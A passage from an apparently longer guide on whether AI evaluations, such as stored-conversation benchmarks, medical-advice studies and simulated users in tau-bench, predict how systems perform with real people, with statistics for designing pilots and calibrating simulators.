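An experiment that lasts a few weeks measures how people treat something new. In the hiring experiment, the share of applicants who picked the AI stayed fairly stable over three months. But only about 8% of applicants applied more than once, so nearly all were meeting the interviewer for the first time. Newcomers in June behaved much like newcomers in March, but we can infer little from that about how someone behaves in a fifth interview. Patients do come back, so their behaviour may change with repeated use. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who talked to ChatGPT daily changed their preferences within 28 days.

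After the AI takes over, the clinic can keep measuring the gap by sending a small random share of patients to a nurse. Suppose that between January and July, mentions of drinking rise from 50% to 58% among patients who see the AI and from 70% to 74% among those who see the nurse. Half of the increase with the AI then has another cause, perhaps a public campaign about alcohol, and the gap has narrowed only from 20 points to 16. Without the nurse's figures, the clinic could attribute the whole increase to patients getting used to the AI.

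Comparing new and returning patients helps explain such a change. If only returning patients open up more, they have probably got used to this interviewer. If new patients do too, people may have grown more comfortable with AI in general, or the vendor may have changed the system, so the clinic should record which version conducted each interview. The nurse group is too small for one clinic to confirm a four-point change within a few months, but the clinic would notice if the gap closed or doubled.

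## Testing whether the evaluation still predicts results with real users

Once the clinic knows that fewer patients mention their drinking to an AI, it has to score the systems with real users and compare the results with the old ones to see whether its tool's score and ranking still hold.

### Four systems that answer questions

One of the clearest early tests of this kind used QuAC, a 2018 collection of conversations in which one paid worker asked another about a passage that only the second could see. Developers give a system the stored questions in order and score it with F1, which measures how much the wording of its answers overlaps with that of the human answers.

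Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, had workers hold 1,446 conversations with four such systems about 100 of QuAC's passages, asking 15,059 questions in total. After each conversation, the workers read the passage and marked the system's answers. They tended to mark "cannot answer" as wrong without checking, so two more people checked each answer and the majority decided.

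| System | Stored questions (F1) | With people (accuracy) | Stored, answerable only | With people, answerable only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 82.6 | 61.8 | 75.9 |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 81.0 | 66.6 | 83.2 |
| HAM | 65.4 | 87.8 | 64.5 | 84.8 |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 87.9 | 66.4 | 85.3 |

F1 and accuracy are different scales, so only the rankings are comparable. GraphFlow ranks above BERT on the stored questions but below it in conversations with people. The 1.6-point gap in those conversations could be chance, since its standard error is about 0.9 points even if we treat every question as independent. But the rest of the data shows clear reasons for it.

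The reversal disappears if we count only questions answerable from the passage. On those questions, GraphFlow leads BERT on both tests, by more than seven points in the test with people. BERT caught up on the unanswerable questions, where the correct response is "cannot answer".

| With people | BERT | GraphFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that were unanswerable | 34.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct on answerable questions | 75.9% | 83.2% |
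| Correct on unanswerable questions | 95.2% | 72.5% |
| Correct on all questions | 82.6% | 81.0% |

The last row is the weighted average from earlier (for BERT, 0.654 × 75.9 + 0.346 × 95.2 = 82.6). In QuAC, 20.2% of the questions are unanswerable. If people had asked both systems questions in that proportion, BERT would have scored 79.8% and GraphFlow 81.0%, matching the benchmark's ranking.

BERT's own responses were partly why people asked it so many unanswerable questions. It responded "cannot answer" to 42.3% of all questions, compared with 14.7% for GraphFlow. Someone who gets no answer has nothing to follow up, so they try another topic, which the passage often doesn't cover either. BERT's next "cannot answer" is then scored as correct. People received a correct answer from the passage to about 50% of their questions with BERT and 66% with GraphFlow, the highest share of the four. Someone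 who wanted information would probably have preferred GraphFlow, although it also gave more made-up answers to unanswerable questions.

Dropping the unanswerable questions still doesn't make the benchmark reliable. On the answerable questions, GraphFlow ranks first on the stored test and third with people. The gaps between the top three systems are small, so I give this new disagreement little weight. But a developer who relied on the filtered test would have picked a different system from the one that did best in conversations with people.

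The workers might have changed topic just as often if a person had kept telling them "cannot answer", so special beliefs about machines aren't needed to explain these results. Their instructions also suggested open questions, such as "What else is interesting?", for when a follow-up was difficult. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a system's replies replace a person's, but it doesn't show the effect of the label.

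### How each question depends on earlier answers

A stored conversation can't respond to the system under test. Write Qᵢ for the i-th question, Aᵢ for the system's answer, H for the human questioner, M for the system and P for the passage. In a real conversation,

Qᵢ ~ H(Q₁, A₁, …, Qᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ₋₁)

Aᵢ ~ M(P, Q₁, A₁, …, Qᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ₋₁, Qᵢ)

In the first line, the person chooses each question after seeing all the earlier questions and answers. In the second, the system answers from the passage and the same history. A wrong answer in the first turn can therefore change every later question.

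In the stored test, the questions and answers come from two people in 2018. With a star for anything on record, the system's task is

Aᵢ ~ M(P, Q*₁, A*₁, …, Q*ᵢ₋₁, A*ᵢ₋₁, Q*ᵢ)

The model's own earlier answers do not appear in this line. The test replaces any wrong answer with the human's correct one before the next question.

Li and colleagues give an example about the pop group Spandau Ballet. The first question is what the band's first internationally successful album was, and a system answers, "They achieved platinum status." A real person then asks what year that happened. In the stored test, the system instead sees the correct answer, the album *Parade*, followed by the question "What songs were in it?" The system may get this right, but no user would have asked it after seeing the system's own answer.

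Leaving the system's own answers in the history is an obvious repair, but it can make the stored questions invalid. In the question about songs, for example, "it" would refer to an album that nobody has mentioned. Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations with ExCorD, the best of the four systems on the benchmark, and found that 23% of the stored questions became invalid. In 44% of those cases, a word such as "it" no longer referred to anything identifiable. In 39%, the question didn't fit the conversation, such as one about whether someone retired after an illness that had not come up. In the other 17%, the question still made sense but had a different correct answer.

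Better systems would reduce the problem but not remove it, because 37% of the questions with a lost reference followed an answer that was correct but different from the one on record. For example, a request for an interesting fact about a band has many good answers, and the stored follow-up question fits only one of them.

Even so, the crude repair of putting the systems' own answers in the history helped. Every F1 score fell (GraphFlow's from 64.9 to 49.6), but the order of the four systems now matched their order in conversations with people, both on all questions and on answerable ones. Li and colleagues also tried a program that detects lost references and puts the missing name back into the question. It found 72% of the invalid questions, and 72% of those it flagged were invalid. With this program, the ranking of the systems was still correct.

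Ranking four systems in the same order is fairly weak evidence, though. When Li and colleagues compared pairs of systems on each passage, every automatic method agreed with people about which system did better for fewer than 70% of passages, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The conversation history can also change scores without changing rankings. *ProactBench* (2026) tests models by replaying stored dialogues in which a different AI model wrote the assistant's earlier replies. *ProactBench* regenerated 20 of these dialogues using another model to write those replies. Individual scores changed, by 5.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the ranking of the 11 tested models remained stable. Twenty dialogues is a small sample, and a strong AI model wrote the replies in both versions. A history full of one system's mistakes could have a larger effect.

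### Medical advice, with and without a user

Users who ask a system for medical advice must understand its answer and decide what to do, steps that question answering doesn't include. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much goes wrong between the system's answer and the user's decision.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right action for each, using a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate. The researchers gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to decide what was wrong and what to do. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search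 engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well as the users on the course of action and better on the conditions. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control group's success at more than 40%.

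The transcripts make it possible to see where the right condition got lost.

| Relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| the model's conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 points were lost because no relevant condition came up in the conversation, and at least another 34 because one came up but the user didn't include it in their final answer.

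Incomplete reports from users explain part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that in 16 the user began with only partial information. In seven of these, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some users asked narrow questions ("Could this be related to stress?"), which limited what the model could suggest. The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly sent to emergency care.

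The second loss may have occurred because users had no way to recognise the good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. A model that gave one well-supported answer might have reduced this loss.

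The scoring may also exaggerate the total loss. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favors long lists, and users gave short ones. The choice of what to do next matters more to a patient's safety, and the gap between the models and their users on that choice was about 12 points, compared with 60 for identifying conditions.

The usual cheaper tests, exam questions and simulated users, would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models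 playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

The models' ranking also changed between stages. When tested without users, Llama 3 did best and Command R+ did worst. In conversation, Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often, yet its users listed the fewest. These differences are small, and chance could explain some of them, but they don't support choosing among the three models by their scores without users.

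The study has a large gap for anyone who owns an evaluation built on human conversations, because nobody in it talked to a doctor. People might have described the headache just as badly to a doctor, who would then have asked better questions. The Würzburg experiment found that people write shorter symptom reports for a chatbot than for a doctor, but Bean's data can't show whether that contributed here. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness and may have forgotten details that a person in pain would mention.

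### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data in the autumn of 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that wouldn't help a user who leaves out the decisive symptom unless the model also asks about it.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot suggests more accurate diagnoses when it interviews the user. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot, assigned at random. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user, either with standard questions from medical training or with questions the model chose. Their lists of possible diagnoses were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led version's. There was no clear difference in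 accuracy between the standard questions and the model's own.

Breda and colleagues checked the lists for the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional. A list counted as correct if that diagnosis was among its first five entries. For 517 of these people, doctors also made lists from the same transcripts, and the chatbot's lists were more accurate. The doctors couldn't ask their own questions, so this comparison doesn't show that the chatbot would be more accurate than a doctor in a consultation.

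The trial improves on Bean's by using real symptoms, but it addresses only the first of the two losses. It measured whether the right diagnosis appeared on the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it or did next. All five versions also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model.

Models from 2026 still don't reliably ask people questions before giving advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on four scripted cases that began with vague messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model offered home care before the patient had answered a single question. No model did this when given a short instruction to ask questions first, but the models still didn't always ask the right ones. In one case, the patient blamed food poisoning for vomiting that could have been a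 diabetic emergency. Without the instruction, none of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, and with it only one did. The test was very small and included no real patients.

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with simulated patients, found that fifteen models scored between 13 and 39 percentage points lower when they had to question a patient than when they read the complete case description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 63.5% to 24.7%, while HuatuoGPT, a specialised medical model, fell from 60.6% to 35.9% and overtook it. The rankings therefore changed here as well, although no real person took part.

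A trial in China could provide more of the missing evidence. According to its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, the trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* states that participants used either DeepSeek or a search engine, and that the researchers planned to compare them with the model alone and with doctors. None of these trials tested the strongest models of late 2026 with real patients, so the size of today's gap is unknown. It could be much smaller than in Bean's study, but an owner would have to measure it.

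### Filters that learned from social media

Early content moderation filters for toxic language mostly learned from posts and comments that people had written to each other. In *ToxicChat* (2023), Lin, Wang and colleagues tested such filters on about 10,000 messages that users had sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, and the filters performed poorly.

The reason is that an insulting social media post contains the insult itself, whereas a chatbot user may politely ask the chatbot to write one, or invent a role-play to get around its rules (a "jailbreak"). Such requests can contain no offensive words, and collections of social media posts have few examples of them, so reweighting the old test data could not have fixed the problem.

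Developers responded by training filters on conversations with AI. Meta's Llama Guard, released later in 2023, classifies both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and in Meta's tests it did better on ToxicChat than general-purpose moderation services. ToxicChat has since become a standard test for such filters, but it will also become outdated. Its messages came from people trying out a research demo in 2023, who may have been more interested in breaking the chatbot than a bank's customers are today.

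### When the old ranking survives

*Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 20 existing fixed tests for models that listen to speech agreed closely with users' votes. In the study, 484 people spoke to six systems and voted 7,500 times on which of two answers was better. GPT-4o did best on the tests, but people preferred a simple combination of a transcription program and a small text model. By contrast, the paper notes that several popular tests of text models correlate above 0.8 with rankings based on users' votes.

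An evaluation can also rank two models correctly but overstate the gap between them. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared how well two models answered 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and morals alone with how well people answered them using those models. Without users, GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 25 points. With users, its lead was 9 points if people went straight to the chatbot, and 5 if they first tried the question themselves. Users left things out when they talked to GPT-4o, and they caught some of Llama's mistakes. GPT-4o was still the better choice, but a company paying extra for it would gain much less than the model-only test suggested.

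The test's format can cause part of the apparent gap between a test and real use. These tests usually make the model answer each question with a single letter, and those scores differed from the users' results by 21 points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer freely, as a chatbot would, the average difference fell to 10 points. An owner who doesn't also test free responses may blame users for a difference that the answer format caused.

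### A paired pilot

A pilot compares each system's old score with its score among real users, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The clinic's tools only read interviews, so every tool can read the same AI interviews, and the clinic can compare the tools patient by patient. But a chatbot creates its own conversations, as BERT and GraphFlow did, so each chatbot needs its own randomly assigned users.

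ChatBench's design is a good template for testing a conversational system. A bank could take 200 problems from its old chats, run the stored messages through the chatbot, and then ask people to bring the same problems to it in their own words. Each problem would then have one score from the stored messages and one from the new conversations, and the bank would already know the right answer. As in Bean's study, the weakness is that people are acting out somebody else's problem, so a smaller trial with customers' own problems should follow.

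The procedure has six steps.

1. Write down the decision that depends on the score, the minimum acceptable result and the number of users, before collecting any data. Keep the same version of each system throughout.
2. Rescore the old test with the scoring rule that the pilot will use. F1 on one side and accuracy on the other can show a change of order but not a change of level.
3. Let people use the system as they will after launch, with the same label, instructions and chance to give up. Count everyone assigned to it, including those who leave.
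4. Judge the outcome that matters, such as the blood test or what the customer did, and not only the system's last message.
5. Record the type of each message and the success rate on each type, so that a drop in the score can be split into input shift and conditional shift.
6. Compare the levels, then the rankings, each with a margin of error. Calculate the margin by resampling whole users, since messages from one person are not independent.

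For rankings, the usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. QuAC's four systems form six pairs, and five of these kept the same order in the evaluation with people, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. On answerable questions alone, the order reversed in two pairs, so τ is 0.33. For the speech models, no test had a τ above 0.33.

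If users vote between pairs of answers, the evaluator first has to turn the votes into a ranking. Li, Held and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength p so that system i beats system j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). A system of strength 3 would win three votes in four against a system of strength 1. They redrew the votes at random 10,000 times to see how much the strengths varied. But votes measure what people like. When the speech users explained their choices, 31% mentioned the level of detail and only 11% mentioned accuracy, so a clinic or a bank shouldn't rely on votes alone.

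For scores on individual problems, an ordinary correlation is useful, but it can be low just because few people tried each problem. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.45 between models' scores when tested alone and their scores when used by people. They calculated that, with the same number of answers per question, the correlation would have been 0.88 to 0.94 if users had made no difference. The 0.45 should be compared with that range rather than with 1.

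### Where to set the threshold

None of these studies sets a cut-off below which an old score should be rejected, and a universal one would make little sense. With two systems, tau can only be 1 or −1. With four, a single swap brings it down to 0.67 even if the swap concerns the two worst systems and nobody planned to use either. A better threshold comes from the decision itself:

cost of trusting the old ranking = best system's score with users − score with users of the system that the old test picks

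Choosing a system by the old test loses nothing on QuAC, because ExCorD came first on both tests. In the clinic, it loses five percentage points, because it means using the first tool, which catches 50% of heavy drinkers in AI interviews, instead of the second, which catches 55%.

I would reject the old score if the system's result with users falls short of the minimum by more than chance can explain, or if trusting the old ranking clearly worsens results by more than a limit the owner set in advance, say two points for the clinic. To keep the score, the clinic should require evidence of the opposite, with the whole margin of error above 60%. A pilot that settles neither question doesn't justify going back to trusting the nurse's interviews. The owner of a chatbot that gives opening hours could reasonably accept a best estimate above the minimum.

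Suppose the clinic's pilot includes 200 heavy drinkers, all interviewed by the AI. The first tool catches 100 of them, or 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 57%. The whole interval is below 60%, so the clinic can reject the old score of 66%. The second tool catches 110, or 55%, with an interval from 48% to 62%. That interval includes 60%, so the pilot doesn't show whether the second tool passes or fails.

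The same data can't settle which tool is better. Suppose the second tool catches 30 patients that the first misses, and the first catches 20 that the second misses. The difference is 10 patients in 200, or 5 points, and its standard error is

√(30 + 20 − 10² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points, so the interval runs from −2 to 12. Had each tool read different patients, the standard error would have been 5 points. Even with pairing, the clinic would need about 780 heavy drinkers for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

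A strict rule also makes it hard for a good tool to pass a small pilot. If patients treated the AI exactly as they treat the nurse, the first tool would still catch 66% of heavy drinkers, but with only 200 heavy drinkers in the pilot, it would have less than an even chance of getting its whole interval above 60%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 490 heavy drinkers. If one patient in five drinks heavily, the clinic would need about 2,450 interviews and blood tests, so it should set the pilot's size and the threshold before anyone sees a result.

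## Deciding whether simulated users can stand in for people

A pilot with thousands of interviews is expensive, and the clinic would have to repeat it for every new version of its AI interviewer. Developers therefore often test conversational systems on simulated users, which are language models that play the user. Unlike stored conversations, simulated users respond to what the system writes. But they can replace people only if they behave as people do toward an AI, and the simulated patients in Bean's medical trial did not.

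### How τ-bench runs a simulated customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, AI systems that talk to a customer and can change records in a company's database. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent gets a policy document and tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings.

A separate language model, GPT-4 in the original version, plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. In one script, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whatever saves the most money. She is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The model writes a message, the agent replies, and the model writes again until it produces a stop signal. It sees the conversation but not the agent's database lookups.

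The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state (here, only the bottle returned) and the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the two possible savings. Yao and colleagues rewrote each script until only one outcome was possible. This makes scoring easy, but it produces customers with unusually clear wishes.

Simulated customers can also repeat a task many times. If an agent solves a task in c of n trials, the estimated chance that it would succeed k times out of k is

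C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a 15/28 chance, or 54%, of succeeding twice out of two. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time, but its chance of solving the same task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. Measuring this with people would take far longer, and they would remember their earlier attempts.

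### Replacing the simulated customer with people

Xuhui Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the US play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with three people per task. The agent was GPT-5.2. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, and measured how closely each one resembled the people with a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

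USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + outcomes + ratings) / 6

D1 covers communication style, such as length and politeness. D2 covers how much information customers give and how early, D3 covers their questions and expressions of doubt, and D4 covers signs of frustration, accusations and changes of approach. Each is an average of several measures, and each measure compares the simulator's value M with the people's value H:

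100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o therefore scores about 7 on that measure.

To score outcomes, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, found the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at each level, and subtracted the average gap from 100. The ratings score measures how closely a model's survey answers about a conversation match those of the person who had it.

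The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing the three groups of human participants with each other gave a score of 92.7, which is about the highest score one could expect from a simulator.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| D1, communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| D2, information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| D3, clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| D4, reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
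| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style accounts for about 7 of the 17 points between them. An owner who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds should look at the outcomes row first, because a simulator can be too polite without affecting the result.

Other differences make the agent's job easier. In one retail task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier gave a name and postcode when asked, and later wasn't sure which order it was in. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, confirmed the item, order number and refund method in one message, and finished in three turns compared with the person's eight. In an airline task, when the agent found the wrong booking, the person replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right booking and told the agent to add bags to the wrong one anyway.

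The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulators giving information early, staying cooperative after errors and rarely showing frustration. That is plausible, but they didn't vary these behaviors one at a time. Their measure of reactions to errors also counts certain words anywhere in a conversation, not just after the agent makes a mistake.

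Using more capable models as simulated users doesn't seem to solve the problem. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82% to 84% of the time when three newer frontier models played the customers, against 63.6% with people. With simulators trained specifically to imitate users, its success rate came within about 10 points of the rate with people. However, the 63.6% is identical to the figure Xuhui Zhou and colleagues obtained with an agent running on the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

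### Errors in both directions

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the bias from using simulated users varied with the simulator, the task and the user, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. With GPT-4o as the agent on all the retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. Overall, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with Americans, a gap of about 5 points. The average gap within a level was larger, at 15.1 points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the overall figures. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded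 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans.

Some of this pattern may be an artefact, because Seshadri and colleagues used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks and to compare them with people. A task that the agent normally solves one time in five has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, so some of the "hardest" tasks were probably labelled that way by chance. The drop from 60% to 39% is less likely to be an artefact, since repeating the simulation would probably have raised the success rate on those tasks towards the 68% average for all retail tasks. But with only three tasks per level, one unusual task can change a level's result substantially.

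The simulation's fit also depended on dialect. Among Americans, the average gap was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the Black speakers, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6%, and the difference was statistically significant after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap between simulation and people was 18.9 points for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who tested only on simulated customers would have missed that the agent served some groups worse.

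Simulation can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, where the user was usually the source of the failure.

### The people were acting too

In both experiments, the human customers followed a script. Seshadri and colleagues told participants not to make up information beyond their instructions. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues used a language model to check whether participants had played their part properly, and kept only the conversations that passed. This filtering may have removed some of the least cooperative people.

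Seshadri's participants, like Bean's, may have forgotten details of a problem that wasn't theirs, which would make them harder for the agent to serve than real customers. But real customers may get angrier, give up sooner or lie to get a refund. Seshadri's participants knew they were talking to an AI, so their behaviour should include some of the partner effect. Neither experiment can show whether simulated users confess embarrassing facts or game a system as real users would, because the participants had no secrets of their own to reveal and nothing to gain.

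### Measuring the gap with real users

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from WildChat, a collection in which people used a chatbot for their own purposes rather than role-playing. The sample had 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model summarised what each user wanted, and 24 simulators pursued the same goals in new conversations with a single AI assistant.

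A language model then described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they made requests, reacted to answers and provided background. Another model turned each description into a list of numbers, so that similar behaviour got similar numbers, and an algorithm sorted the lists into 500 groups. This made it possible to compare the share of real conversations in each group, P(c), with the share of simulated ones, Q(c):

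KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large if real users often behave in ways that the simulator rarely does. Swapping P and Q shows whether the simulator often behaves in ways that real users rarely do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence covers both by comparing each set of shares with their average, M = (P + Q) / 2:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The measure is 0 if the shares are identical. The descriptions are essential. When Mehri and colleagues grouped the raw conversations instead, every simulator looked close to real users, mainly because the simulators and the users discussed the same subjects. The groups of descriptions also made sense to people. Given three descriptions, two of them from the same group, 15 volunteers picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

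For coding, the divergence between two sets of real users with similar goals was 0.028, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, diverged from real users by 0.246. It rarely wrote the terse, commanding messages that real users did, and it added greetings and thanks. For writing, its divergence was 0.466, compared with 0.020 between real users. Part of these gaps may exist because the real users had talked to an older assistant.

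To reduce the gap, Mehri and colleagues randomly chose one of two simulators for each conversation. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the coding divergence from 0.246 to 0.226, only about a tenth of the way to the level of real users. Mixing helps when the two simulators miss different behaviours. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 31B behave similarly, and combining them matched real users less closely than using Gemma alone.

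### When more realistic means less useful

A simulator that sounds more human doesn't necessarily give more accurate results. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) compared several ways of giving a simulator a personality. With GPT-5.4 mini as the simulator, the success rate differed from people's by 22 points when it used the personality that a judge found hardest to tell from a person, and by 9 points when it had no personality.

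Simulators can also rank agents incorrectly. Hengguang Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, 2026) used six simulators to rank nine agents and compared their rankings with one based on real users' reactions. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to real users' overall behaviour, but it put 10 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. A less realistic simulator from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which uses a profile of a user's knowledge and writing style, got 6 pairs wrong.

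Hengguang Zhou and colleagues also planted ten faults in simulated users, for example by telling them to approve broken work. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten, and three other sets of measures each detected five or six. The team's own set detected all ten, but this result is less impressive because the team also designed the faults.

Telling a simulator to act more like a person can make it less realistic. When Xuhui Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and show frustration, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated search users wrote 37.5 words per message, while real ones wrote 12.8. After the prompt was rewritten, a classifier could still tell the two apart about as easily as before. Only changing the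 model's weights closed the gap.

A simulator trained on real conversations can stand in for people talking to an AI only if those conversations were also with an AI. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained small models on 87,677 support chats between customers and staff. Volunteers found the best model's conversations about as realistic as the real ones. But those customers had been writing to a person, so a simulator that imitated them perfectly would still write as people do to a person rather than to an AI, which is the problem it was meant to solve.

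### Rules for using simulators

Simulated users are well suited to finding faults that don't depend much on how people choose to behave. They can reveal whether an agent crashes, breaks company policy, uses the wrong tool or gives a different result each time, and whether an update broke something that used to work. Success shows only that the agent can handle that simulator. When conversations fail, a developer should read them before changing the agent, because the simulated user may have caused the failure.

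A clinic needs real people to find out how common each kind of behaviour is. How often a simulated heavy drinker mentions drinking depends on its prompt and training, so if the clinic writes "you are ashamed of your drinking" into the prompt, the result reflects the clinic's own guess. Simulation can still help with the other part of the weighted average, which is how well the AI interviewer and screening tool handle each kind of patient. For example, the clinic could use simulated patients to estimate how well they handle a terse patient, then weight that estimate by the share of real patients who are terse. It should still check that real terse patients give similar results.

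Claims about success rates with real users, close rankings, disclosure, gaming, reliance or particular groups of users also need people. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. To calibrate a simulator on such a sample, an owner can take these steps:

1. Run the human sample like the paired pilot, preferably with people who have real problems of their own. Cover every subject area and level of difficulty, and include enough people from each important group.
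2. Run the simulator on the same tasks with the same version of the agent. Use separate runs to decide which tasks are difficult.
3. Adjust the simulator on some of the human conversations and test it on the others, with different people and tasks.
4. Compare success rates first, overall and for each type of task and group of users. Then compare the reasons for failure, and only then the style.
5. Repeat the comparison with a simulator from another model family. If the decision changes with the simulator, rely on people.

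Adjustment doesn't always help. Kantharuban and Mueller built a system that turns a recorded conversation into instructions for playing that user, and replayed 483 human τ-bench conversations with it. The error in the agent's success rate fell from 21 points to 12 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the simulator, but rose from 21 to 35 with Llama 3.1 8B.

An owner can also leave the simulator unchanged and correct the agent's score. Suppose a bank's agent succeeds on 80% of 2,000 simulated tasks. On another 200 tasks, it succeeds 78% of the time with the simulator and 63% with people. Subtracting this 15-point difference from the original 80% gives a corrected score of 65%.

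The correction is precise only if the agent usually succeeds on the same tasks with the simulator as with people. Suppose that, of the 200 tasks, there are 50 where the agent succeeds only with the simulator and 20 where it succeeds only with people. The corrected score has a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 73%. The 200 human results alone give 63%, with a narrower interval from about 56% to 70%. The bank should therefore report the human result and use the simulator only to look for faults.

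## Correcting scores, models and conversations

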